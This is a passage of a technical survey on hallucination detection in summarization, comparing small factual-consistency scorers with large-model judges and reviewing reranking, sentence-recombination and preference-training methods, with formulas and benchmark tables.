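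Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from better labels or more realistic summaries. A model trained on Falsesum's sentences and Adversarial NLI averaged 0.808. Relabelling those sentences with FLAN-PaLM raised the average to 0.853. Using TrueTeacher's summaries instead, with enough labels flipped to match Falsesum's error rate, raised it to 0.855. The two changes therefore helped about equally, and combining them gave 0.864.

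The older training data also worked poorly on new text. The researchers trained T5 on 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and tested it on summaries of XSum articles. T5 scored 0.651 with FactCC's examples and 0.697 with Falsesum's, far below the 0.850 it scored with Adversarial NLI alone. With TrueTeacher's examples, it scored 0.857. The test somewhat favoured TrueTeacher, because the models that wrote its training summaries had been trained on XSum.

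### Smaller scorers and smaller datasets

AlignScore is a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters. Its developers gathered 4.7 million training examples from existing datasets for seven language tasks, so they didn't need a large model to label them. MiniCheck's training set has only 35,000 examples, 21,000 of them from Adversarial NLI. GPT-4 helped write and label the other 14,000, which were designed to require evidence from several sentences.

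In one of MiniCheck's two procedures, GPT-4 writes a source to fit a claim. An invented example is the claim "The clinic has 40 beds and stays open at night". For each of its two facts, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support the fact only when combined. For the beds, these could be "The clinic has twice as many beds as the hospice" and "The hospice has 20 beds". GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all four sentences, and the claim is labeled "supported". A second document leaves out the size of the hospice, so the claim becomes unsupported, although the shorter claim "The clinic stays open at night" is still supported. Because the same claim appears with different labels, the scorer has to use the document to determine which label applies.

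The other procedure starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarizes each third of it in one sentence. A program then removes sentences from the document one at a time, and each fact in the summary is rechecked against what remains.

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets with human labels, four of summaries and the rest mostly of answers to questions. On the benchmark's 13,000 test items, the MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. The same base model trained on all of Adversarial NLI, without GPT-4's examples, scored 61.4%.

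Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open is even smaller, with 110 million parameters. The company keeps most details of its training confidential, including the number of examples. However, Tamber and colleagues, many of them from Vectara, disclose that the data include RAGTruth's human-labelled training set.

### Explanations as training data

Later projects used the large model's reasons as well as its verdicts. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes FineSumFact, a dataset built from 10,877 documents, including news, meetings, government reports and medical papers. Ten models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the documents. Llama-3-70B then explained whether each sentence of a summary was faithful and named the type of any error. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting 102,640 labelled summaries.

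Training on FineSumFact raised the smaller model's balanced accuracy on single sentences from 57.4% to 73.4%, while Llama-3-70B scored 77.3%. Training the same small model on about 5,900 human-labelled summaries gave 69.8%, even though those summaries came from the same datasets as the test. But the human labels marked each sentence only as right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more examples from that of richer ones. More data didn't always help, since a quarter of FineSumFact gave 71.6% and half of it gave 69.4%.

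Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, put more work into filtering. They started with 52,000 labeled examples from public datasets and asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for a verdict and an explanation on each. They dropped an example if the verdict contradicted the label, if the explanation didn't make Llama-3.1-8B more confident of the right answer, or if the example did little to help with a varied set of other cases. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining 28,000 examples.

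Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict. The model reached a macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets, compared with 81.2 without the filtering. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of errors it catches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful labels.

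### Training on triplets

Yamada and Arase trained a scorer on direct contrasts between a faithful and an unfaithful output for the same source. They used RAGTruth's summaries, answers and descriptions of data, all with human labels. Their model is RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters. It turns the source a, a faithful output g⁺ and an unfaithful output g⁻ into lists of numbers, and the loss is

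L = max(0, α + d(a, g⁺) − d(a, g⁻)) + CE

where d is one minus the cosine similarity, and CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifying one of the outputs. The first term is zero only if the unfaithful output is farther from the source than the faithful one by at least α, which was 1. With distances of 0.2 and 0.9, the penalty is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

Only training requires the triplets. At inference, the model classifies a single output against its source, so a reranker could score each candidate separately.

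Over all three tasks, the model had an F1 of 69.5 for detecting unfaithful outputs, just ahead of GPT-4o's 68.8. On summaries it scored only 41.4 against GPT-4o's 63.6, and only a third of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. The same model trained without the triplets scored 30.3. Yamada and Arase suspect that a small model has difficulty comparing a long article with a short summary. RoBERTa's 512-token limit also truncates many articles.

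The following table lists the scorers with the results their developers report. The AlignScore figure comes from *MiniCheck*, and the HHEM figure comes from Tamber and colleagues. The measures and tests differ, so the figures in the last column can't be used to rank the scorers.

| Scorer | Parameters | Training examples | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 1.4 million, plus Adversarial NLI | FLAN-PaLM | 0.878 area under the curve, older summaries |
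| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | Existing datasets | 70.4% balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 35,000 | GPT-4 and Adversarial NLI | 74.7% balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | Undisclosed | Partly human (RAGTruth) | 65.8% balanced accuracy, four summary tests |
| FineSumFact model | 8 billion | 102,640 | Llama-3-70B | 73.4% balanced accuracy, summary sentences |
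| Triplet model | 125 million | 13,830 outputs | Human (RAGTruth) | 41.4 F1, summaries |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | Existing datasets, checked by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 macro-F1, 12 datasets |

### Small scorers against large-model judges

Tamber and colleagues compare models directly on summaries. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy when it judges a whole summary at once. The large models and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training, used the step-by-step prompt from Luo and colleagues' ChatGPT study.

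| Model | Older news summaries | RAGTruth | Meetings | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| TrueTeacher, 11 billion | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
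| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

The scorers with fewer than a billion parameters trail GPT-4o by 11 to 19 points on average. A later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck comes within four points. Size alone isn't enough. TrueTeacher is larger than that MiniCheck but does much worse, and Llama-3.1-8B without special training does no better than AlignScore.

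Some small scorers improve when they score one claim at a time. When Llama-3.3-70B split the summaries into claims, HHEM's result on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, and the smaller MiniCheck's average rose from 62.5% to 68.8%. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's average fell slightly, to 71.2%. Splitting the summaries this way adds a large model to the scoring step, which removes much of the reason for using a small one.

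*FaithBench* makes every model look weak because of how Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose its summaries. They collected summaries that ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote of the same passages. They kept the passages for which five automatic checkers often disagreed about the summaries, and people labelled the 660 summaries that remained after further cleaning. HHEM, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o were among the five checkers, so their scores on this set are probably lower than they would be on a random sample.

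Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0% by showing it the other nine summaries of the same passage with their human labels. This helps compare generators on a fixed set of articles, but a user's new document has no labelled summaries to show the model.

FaithLens, the best small scorer on Si and colleagues' 12 datasets, matched large models from 2025. Its macro-F1 was 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, 82.1 for o3 and 80.7 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Sampling error is around one point with about 1,200 test items, so FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. On the four datasets of summaries, FaithLens averaged 84.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 84.6 and MiniCheck 73.7. FaithLens is slower than a classifier of the same size that outputs only a label, because it writes out its reasoning and an explanation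 before each verdict.

### Mislabelled test items

All these results depend on human labels, and some of the labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 items from 14 test sets, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact, and had four large models judge every item. People reviewed an item if a model's judgment contradicted the label and its reasoning passed further automatic checks. Of the 344 items reviewed, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole sample) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

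The labels on the summaries changed more than most. The number labeled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21 in the CNN/DailyMail sample and from 50 to 31 among the interview summaries. Under the old labels, a scorer lost points for correctly judging the relabeled summaries faithful.

After the corrections, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth place among nine models, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1, previously just behind it, rose to 85.4, and to 88.7 when the prompt included nine worked examples. But the correction method could favour large models. People reviewed only labels that differed from the judgment of at least one of four large models, so wrong labels that matched all four stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models may make similar mistakes. Si and colleagues also used the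 corrected items.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in two older sets of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed labels that differed from the answers of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both models' answers differed from the label, the reviewers judged the models correct in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. The reviewers had read the models' explanations before deciding, which may have influenced them.

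Careful annotators also disagree. Most of FaithBench's annotators were specialists, but before they discussed their answers, they sometimes agreed no more often than chance would predict. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of news summaries in which experts' ratings did not correlate with crowd workers' ratings. A difference of two or three points between scorers therefore means little unless it appears on several test sets.

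### Long sources, other languages and specialist texts

Most sources in these tests are short. The middle half of FaithBench's passages are 106 to 380 words long, and the documents in MiniCheck's synthetic training data average fewer than 200. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that entailment and question-answering methods become less reliable on longer inputs. One remedy they describe, INFUSE, adds source sentences step by step until it has the smallest set needed to judge each summary sentence.

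Small scorers also have trouble when the evidence is spread out. On HoVer, where checking a claim requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 74.9 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 85.3 for o1 with worked examples. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, the scores were 59.3 and 75.1.

Llama-3.1-405B generated some of the training claims for ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter scorer, from chains of articles. One chain starts with the fact that computers can execute programs, and the question of what a program is leads to a second article that answers it. A claim that combines the two facts is supported only when both articles are present. Adding 25,200 such examples to the training data raised ClearCheck's score on HoVer from 75.6 to 81.0 and on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0.

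There is less evidence for languages other than English. MiniCheck's training data are all in English. Gekhman and colleagues trained a multilingual version of T5 on entailment data and then added 100,000 TrueTeacher examples. With English examples, accuracy improved in 32 of 45 languages. With the same number of examples split among English, French, Spanish and German, it improved in 35, and the area under the curve across all test items rose from 0.716 to 0.753. The test averages only 70 items per language, so the result for any single language is uncertain.

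Large judges can have the same weakness. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a benchmark from November 2026, covers hallucinations not only in summaries. On one part of the test, GPT-5.4 was 71.3% accurate in English and 63.1% in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84–85% in both.

In specialist fields, it is hard to tell whether low scores come from poor labels or from real difficulty. ExpertQA contains answers to experts' questions. On its original labels, no model tested in *MiniCheck* had a balanced accuracy above 60%. On Seo and colleagues' corrected sample, FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 79.6 and AlignScore 75.0. The measures differ, and Seo and colleagues also removed claims that nobody could check, but the change is large enough to suggest that the original test measured the scorers poorly. Because ExpertQA contains answers rather than summaries, these results are only indirect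 evidence about summarizing medical or legal documents.

### Ranking within one source

None of the results above directly measure how well a scorer ranks candidate summaries of the same source. LLM-AggreFact pools claims from thousands of sources and compares each score with a fixed threshold. Gekhman and colleagues report the area under the curve, which doesn't need a threshold, but they also pool summaries of different sources.

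A scorer can have high balanced accuracy and still be poor at choosing between two summaries of the same source. In a hypothetical test of 100 sources with two candidate summaries each, both candidates are faithful for 40 sources, neither is for another 40, and exactly one is for the remaining 20. The scorer passes every candidate in the first group and rejects every candidate in the second. In the mixed group, it passes both candidates for half of the sources and rejects both for the other half. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but it does no better than chance on the mixed sources, the only ones where the choice affects faithfulness.

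*MiniCheck* notes that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so near-ties between candidates are likely. FaithLens outputs only "faithful" or "hallucinated", so a reranker would have to choose at random among the candidates that pass or use the model's probability for its verdict.

Large-model judges may also have trouble ranking good summaries. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) cites earlier findings that such judges can separate good summaries from bad ones but can't tell which of the good ones is best. Those findings concern general quality, and a reranker doesn't need to order two fully faithful candidates by faithfulness. Its harder task is to distinguish a faithful candidate from one with a single small error.

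FaithBench and RAGTruth could be used to test ranking properly, since they contain ten and six labelled summaries of each source, respectively. For 130 of the 150 news articles in RAGTruth's test set, the six models produced both faithful and unfaithful summaries, so a perfect scorer could have picked a faithful one. But Bao and colleagues report accuracy over all summaries together. Yamada and Arase do too, although their triplets already pair a faithful output with an unfaithful one for the same source. The summaries in both sets also come from different generators. Several samples from one strong generator would probably be more alike, so fewer sources would have both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and the scorer would have to detect smaller differences.

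## 2024–2026: choosing among summaries written by large models

Classifying summaries correctly is only one step towards choosing well among them. Since 2024, several studies have directly tested methods for choosing among summaries that one large language model wrote for the same source. Most of the generators are Meta Llama models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

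### Choosing eight tokens at a time

When a language model writes a token, components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) suspected that unsupported statements are more likely when the heads give heavy weight to the model's own recent words and little to the source.

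They measure this by comparing two averages. Suppose the source has N tokens and the model has written t − 1 tokens of the summary. For each head, A_source is the average weight on the N source tokens and A_new is the average weight on the t − 1 new ones. The lookback ratio is

LR = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

Because these are averages per token, a head can put most of its attention on the source and still have a low ratio. For example, if the source has 1,000 tokens, the summary so far has 50, and a head puts 80% of its attention on the source, then A_source is 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008, A_new is 0.2/50 = 0.004, and the ratio is about 0.17.

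Lookback Lens is a logistic classifier that uses these ratios. It averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text, which gives a list of 1,024 numbers, v, and computes

P(faithful) = σ(w · v + b)

where w contains one learned weight per head and b is a constant. The words of the source and the summary are not part of the input. Some weights are positive and others negative, so for some heads more attention to the source goes with faithful text, and for others less does. Classifiers that used only one of these groups were less accurate.

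For training data, LLaMA-2-7B summarized 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. About half of the summaries had at least one. People checked 70 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-4o on 97%.

To write a new summary, the system samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the summary is complete. It can't score single tokens, because at each step all possible next tokens share the same attention pattern. In one example, greedy search wrote "$100m (£64m)", a sum that was not in the article. The classifier gave low scores to continuations with unsupported content like this, so the system dropped them before they could affect the rest of the summary.

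GPT-4o then judged summaries of 1,000 XSum articles. The table shows the percentage it found correct, for continuations of different lengths.

| What chose the continuations | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy search) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Lookback Lens | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% |
| Vectara's entailment scorer | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% |
| Entailment scorer trained on the small dataset | – | 44.1% | – |
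| Classifier on the model's 28th layer | 47.2% | 48.9% | 47.1% |

With eight tokens, Lookback Lens raised the share of correct summaries by 9.6 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.2 points if the two sets of summaries are independent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A 2023 entailment scorer from Vectara did as well with eight tokens and better with 16, but it had been trained on about 731,000 examples. When Chuang and colleagues trained an entailment model on the same small dataset as Lookback Lens, using it to choose gave worse results than greedy search.

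The last row shows that a high detection score does not guarantee better choices among summaries. That classifier uses the hidden states from one of the generator's layers. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.95 on held-out CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 0.85 for Lookback Lens, but the summaries it chose on XSum were no better than those from greedy search.

Two features of the test could make Lookback Lens look better or worse than it is. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. The baseline is greedy search instead of a random choice among the eight continuations, so the 9.6-point difference combines the effects of sampling and selection.

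### Using the classifier on another model

A classifier that needs attention weights works only with models whose internals the developer can access, and each new model may need new training data. Chuang and colleagues tried to avoid retraining when they moved to LLaMA-2-13B, which has 1,600 attention heads. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's.

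With this translation, the old classifier raised the 13B model's share of correct XSum summaries by 3.2 points, from 52.9%. This gain is less than two standard errors if the samples are independent. Vectara's scorer, which uses only the text and so needs no translation, reached 59.6%. When the task also changed from summarization to question answering, the transferred classifier produced no significant gain.

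Transfer between model families looks harder. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of heads in the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04. One head's ratio was nearly maximal in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

Their alternative, LEMON, is a neural network designed so that the numbering of the heads doesn't affect its output. They train it on labelled text from several models and apply it to other models. In tests with 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest competing method by up to 14 points of area under the ROC curve. The tests measure how well LEMON detects unsupported statements and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content), so they don't show how well it would choose among summaries.

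The ratios can also come from a separate small model run on the finished summary. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, adding features that track how the small model's prediction of each token changes from layer to layer. On RAGTruth's summaries, its best classifier had an F1 of 0.46, close to 0.47 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo but well below 0.59 for a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. Only about a third of the summaries it flagged contained unsupported material.

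Lakara and colleagues also report that larger models were worse at detecting their own errors. F1 fell from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.68 and then 0.56 for the largest. But F1 depends heavily on the share of summaries with errors, which also fell, from 76% to 52% and 31%. Flagging every summary would have scored 0.86, 0.68 and 0.47. Only the largest model's classifier clearly beat those scores, so the results don't establish that better models' errors are harder to detect.

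### Adding agreement between samples

A scorer that compares each candidate only with the source ignores what the generator's other samples contain. ConSUM, the method that Soetedjo and colleagues published in 2026, uses both kinds of evidence. A candidate's final score is

S(y) = w × Z(agreement) + (1 − w) × Z(support)

Support is the candidate's score against the source on FENICE or FIZZ, two metrics that split a summary into short facts and check each one with an entailment model. For agreement, the generator writes further samples r₁ to r_M, and

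agreement = (1/M) × Σⱼ u(y, rⱼ)

where u is MENLI, a metric that uses an entailment model to compare two summaries. Z subtracts the average over all candidates and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the two measures on the same scale. Choosing the candidate that agrees best with other samples is known as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Soetedjo and colleagues settled on 16 candidates, 64 further samples and a weight w of 0.75, so agreement counts three times as much as support. Drawing the further samples separately helped. When Llama-3's 16 CNN/DailyMail candidates were also used as the comparison set, the combined method with FENICE scored a ROUGE-1 of 34.6, slightly below the 34.8 without reranking. With 64 separate samples, it scored 35.3.

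Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues show in *Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency* how agreement can correct the scorer. In their example, the source reports that Blue Origin launched its New Shepard rocket with six tourists on board. The candidate with the highest support score, 0.99, attributes the flight to "Jeff Bezos' firm". The source doesn't mention Bezos, so this candidate is true but unfaithful. A candidate that mentions only the rocket and the six tourists has a support score of 0.98, but its average agreement is 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the Bezos candidate. With a weight of 0.75, its final score is 0.66 and the Bezos candidate's is −0.96.

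When the candidates are nearly tied on support, the scaling also magnifies differences that may be noise. In the example, all four support scores lie between 0.96 and 0.99, so dividing by their small standard deviation turns a difference of 0.01 into one of 0.77.

Agreement fails when most samples contain the same error. Suppose that 11 of 16 candidates and 70% of the further samples name the wrong defendant in a trial, and that the support scores are perfect, high for every correct candidate and low for every wrong one. If u is 1 when two summaries name the same person and 0 otherwise, the wrong candidates have an agreement of 0.7 and the correct ones 0.3. Both measures divide the candidates into the same two groups, so after scaling, both show a gap of 2.16 between the groups, in opposite directions. Because agreement has the larger weight, the wrong candidates win by 0.75 × 2.16 − 0.25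 × 2.16 = 1.08. With any agreement weight below 0.5, a correct candidate would have won.

The next table shows average FIZZ scores when FENICE supplies the support score. The older models are BART, PEGASUS and T5, with sampled candidates.

| Selection by | Older models, CNN/DailyMail | Older models, XSum | Llama-3, CNN/DailyMail | Llama-3, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.4 | 16.9 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
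| Support alone | 55.8 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Agreement alone | 47.3 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Both | 52.4 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Oracle | 84.2 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 50.8 |

Reranking helped Llama-3 less than it helped the older models. On CNN/DailyMail, support alone closed 20% of the gap between Llama-3's ordinary summaries and the oracle, compared with 37% for the older models. Agreement alone did not help Llama-3, and adding it to support reduced the gain.

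The order is reversed on MENLI's summarization score. For Llama-3 on CNN/DailyMail, this score was 21.7 without reranking, 21.2 with support alone and 31.1 with both. Neither MENLI nor FIZZ is an independent test, because MENLI also measured agreement during selection and FIZZ works much like FENICE. ROUGE-1, which had no role in the selection, barely changed, at 34.8, 35.2 and 35.3 respectively.

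The human evaluation can't show whether adding agreement is worthwhile, because it included no summaries chosen by support alone. Three crowd workers rated BART's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, so there are no human ratings for Llama-3. The differences in average factuality were tiny: on a five-point scale, the combined method scored 4.87 with FENICE and 4.77 with FIZZ, compared with 4.79 without reranking and 4.74 for agreement alone. Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the workers, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but for each article they used only the two workers who agreed best.

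### Recombining sentences from several candidates

If every candidate summary contains an unfaithful sentence, choosing among whole summaries cannot give a faithful result, but combining faithful sentences from different candidates could. For example, if each summary has three sentences, and each sentence is independently faithful with probability 0.7, a summary is entirely faithful 34% of the time. With four candidates, a perfect scorer finds a faithful summary 81% of the time. If it can choose the first, second and third sentences separately from any of the candidates, it succeeds (1 − 0.3⁴)³ = 97.6% of the time.

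Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, put this idea into practice. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who developed QAGS.) The generator writes 12 summaries, and a program collects their sentences and removes exact duplicates. Each sentence i gets a utility uᵢ that combines its coverage, measured by the words it shares with the source, and its faithfulness, measured by MiniCheck. Each pair of sentences also gets a similarity Rᵢⱼ. In the basic version of the method, the system chooses the set of at most B sentences with the highest value of

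Σᵢ uᵢ − α × Σ_{i<j} Rᵢⱼ

The second sum prevents the system from choosing the same fact in three wordings, and α sets its weight. The main version replaces this penalty with a determinant. For two sentences with similarity R, the determinant is roughly u₁²u₂²(1 − R²), which is large only when both sentences are good and they differ. The system then sorts the chosen sentences by the position of the closest matching sentence in the source. It doesn't rewrite them, since rewriting could introduce new errors.

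The gains were largest on Multi-News, where each source consists of several articles. PRIMERA is an older model for summarizing multiple documents.

| System | ROUGE-1 | MiniCheck | AlignScore | FaithLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 41.1 | 63.1 | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| PRIMERA, recombined | 36.7 | 85.4 | 71.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recombined | 32.2 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 95.1 |

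The MiniCheck gains are weak evidence of improved faithfulness because MiniCheck was also used to select the sentences. AlignScore and FaithLens results, which were not used for selection, also improved, and this is better evidence. Three different selection algorithms gave Llama-3.1-8B nearly the same AlignScore results, between 72.4 and 72.6, so the benefit comes mainly from the candidates and their scores.

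The case is weaker for single articles from CNN/DailyMail. Llama-3.1-8B's AlignScore rose from 75.1 to 79.6 and its FaithLens score did not change significantly, while its ROUGE-1 fell from 39.0 to 26.4. AlignScore may also reward copying. On the same articles, BART, which copies heavily, had an AlignScore of 91.6 and the newer Qwen3.5-9B only 65.2, but their FaithLens scores were almost equal, at 98.0 and 98.7. The selector's coverage score also favors copied wording, because it counts words shared with the source.

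In a blind comparison of 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries, student annotators preferred the recombined summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. Only one student judged each pair. The students rated the recombined summaries higher for consistency with the source, 4.47 against 4.03 out of 5, and slightly lower for coherence, 4.36 against 4.42. The largest gain was in conciseness, although the recombined BART summaries tended to be longer than the ordinary ones, so a general preference for the recombined summaries may have influenced all the ratings.

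Recombination can also create errors that MiniCheck's scores don't reflect. If one candidate's "He denied the charges" ends up after a sentence about a different man, the pronoun refers to the wrong person, but MiniCheck scored the sentence before it was moved. Errors within a sentence can survive too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the article they quote says that Sami al-Saadi, a Libyan dissident, accused Britain of involvement in his kidnapping and return to Libya, where he said the regime had tortured him. The recombined summary has him accusing Britain of involvement in "his kidnapping and torture", which overstates the charge. It still received a MiniCheck score of 95.8, compared with 95.2 for the ordinary summary.

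The study compares recombination to SimCLS and SummaReranker, which learned to predict ROUGE, but not to choosing a whole summary by its MiniCheck score. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain comes from recombining sentences and how much from selecting with MiniCheck.

### Choosing by similarity alone

The simplest rival uses no scorer. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, choose the candidate that shares the most distinct words, on average, with the others. The score of candidate i among M candidates is

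(1/(M − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} shared(i, j)/|V|

where shared(i, j) is the number of distinct words in both texts and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The idea is that a fact in many candidates is probably correct and important, so the best summary is the one that contains most of the common facts. Jain and colleagues state the underlying assumption openly: for each property of the text, the most frequent version is the right one. Nothing in the score depends on the source.

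On XSum, the method raised Llama-13B's ROUGE-2 from 9.2 for a random candidate to 10.4, and Llama-30B's from 10.7 to 12.1. For Codex, an OpenAI model, the score rose from 19.7 to 21.0, but picking the candidate with the highest average token probability did slightly better, at 21.4. These are small gains in similarity to a reference summary, and they are little evidence of greater faithfulness. The method was more useful for computer programs, where it raised Codex's success rate on one benchmark from 43.5% to 53.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because good and bad programs differed more in the words they shared with other samples than good and bad summaries did.

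### Training the generator instead

A detector can also help train the generator, as FactCC did for EFactSum. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested this on discharge instructions written from hospital records. The model writes a summary, a detector marks unsupported content, and the model revises those parts. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of original and revised summaries, raising the probability of the revised version relative to the original.

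They tried two detectors: MedCAT, which links medical terms in the summary and the record to standard vocabularies, and a language model prompted with a list of error types. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the errors.

| System | Errors |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 22 |
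| Preference training with MedCAT | 15 |
| Training on clinicians' own summaries | 57 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 |

The fall from 29 to 15 is about two standard errors if the errors occur independently, while the fall to 22 could easily be chance. The model contradicted the record eight times both before and after preference training. The improvement came entirely from fewer unsupported additions, the type of error that a detector that matches medical terms should catch most easily.

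GPT-5 was included only as a prompted comparison, without selection or revision, so the results don't show whether it would benefit from a reranker. It made more errors than Llama-3.1-8B, but clinicians rated its summaries more relevant, at 4.08 against 3.23 out of 5. The error figures are raw counts, so a summary that includes more relevant information also has more chances to be wrong.

TrueBrief trains the generator in a similar way but without a detector. Lakara and colleagues take a good summary, have a language model insert errors such as false names or unsupported sentences, and train the generator to prefer the original. They use GPT-4o to estimate the share of supported statements in the resulting summaries.

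| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained on good summaries only | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

For the two larger models, adding bad examples brought no visible benefit over training on good summaries alone, possibly because these models already avoid errors as crude as the inserted ones. The smallest model did worse with more extreme errors. It scored 77% when one sentence in each bad summary contained unsupported material, but 71% when at least half of the text did.

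Training and reranking can also be combined by having a reranker choose among the trained model's summaries. Training would raise the average quality of the candidates, but if it also made them more alike, the reranker would have less to choose from. Neither study tests this combination.

### When more candidates stop helping

With the pass-or-fail scorer in the first section, extra candidates could raise the success rate toward a ceiling but never lower it. With finely graded ratings, the effect of extra candidates instead depends on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

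Suppose first that each rating equals the candidate's true quality plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain over a random candidate is

gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

where ρ is the correlation between rating and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Each fourfold increase adds less than the one before, but the gain never shrinks.

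It can shrink if a few unfaithful candidates receive the very highest ratings. Suppose 80% of candidates are faithful, 19% have errors that the scorer recognizes, and 1% have errors that it rates above everything else. The system then shows a faithful summary only if none of the N candidates belongs to the last group and at least one is faithful:

P(N) = 0.99ᴺ − 0.19ᴺ

The probability that the selected summary is faithful is 80% with one candidate, 94.4% with two and 96.3% with three. It then falls to 92.3% with eight and 85.1% with 16. With 23 or more candidates, the reranked summary is less reliable than a single sample, and with 64 the probability is 52.6%. A scorer that makes a serious mistake on only one in 100 candidates can therefore do harm if there are enough candidates.

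Jain and colleagues prove a limit on how much choosing the best sample can help, even with a perfect scorer. If a good summary should have k independent properties, such as mentioning particular facts, the best of n samples has on average at most √(k × ln(n)/2) more of them than a typical sample. They note that the bound is loose, but going from 8 samples to 64 raises it by only 41%.

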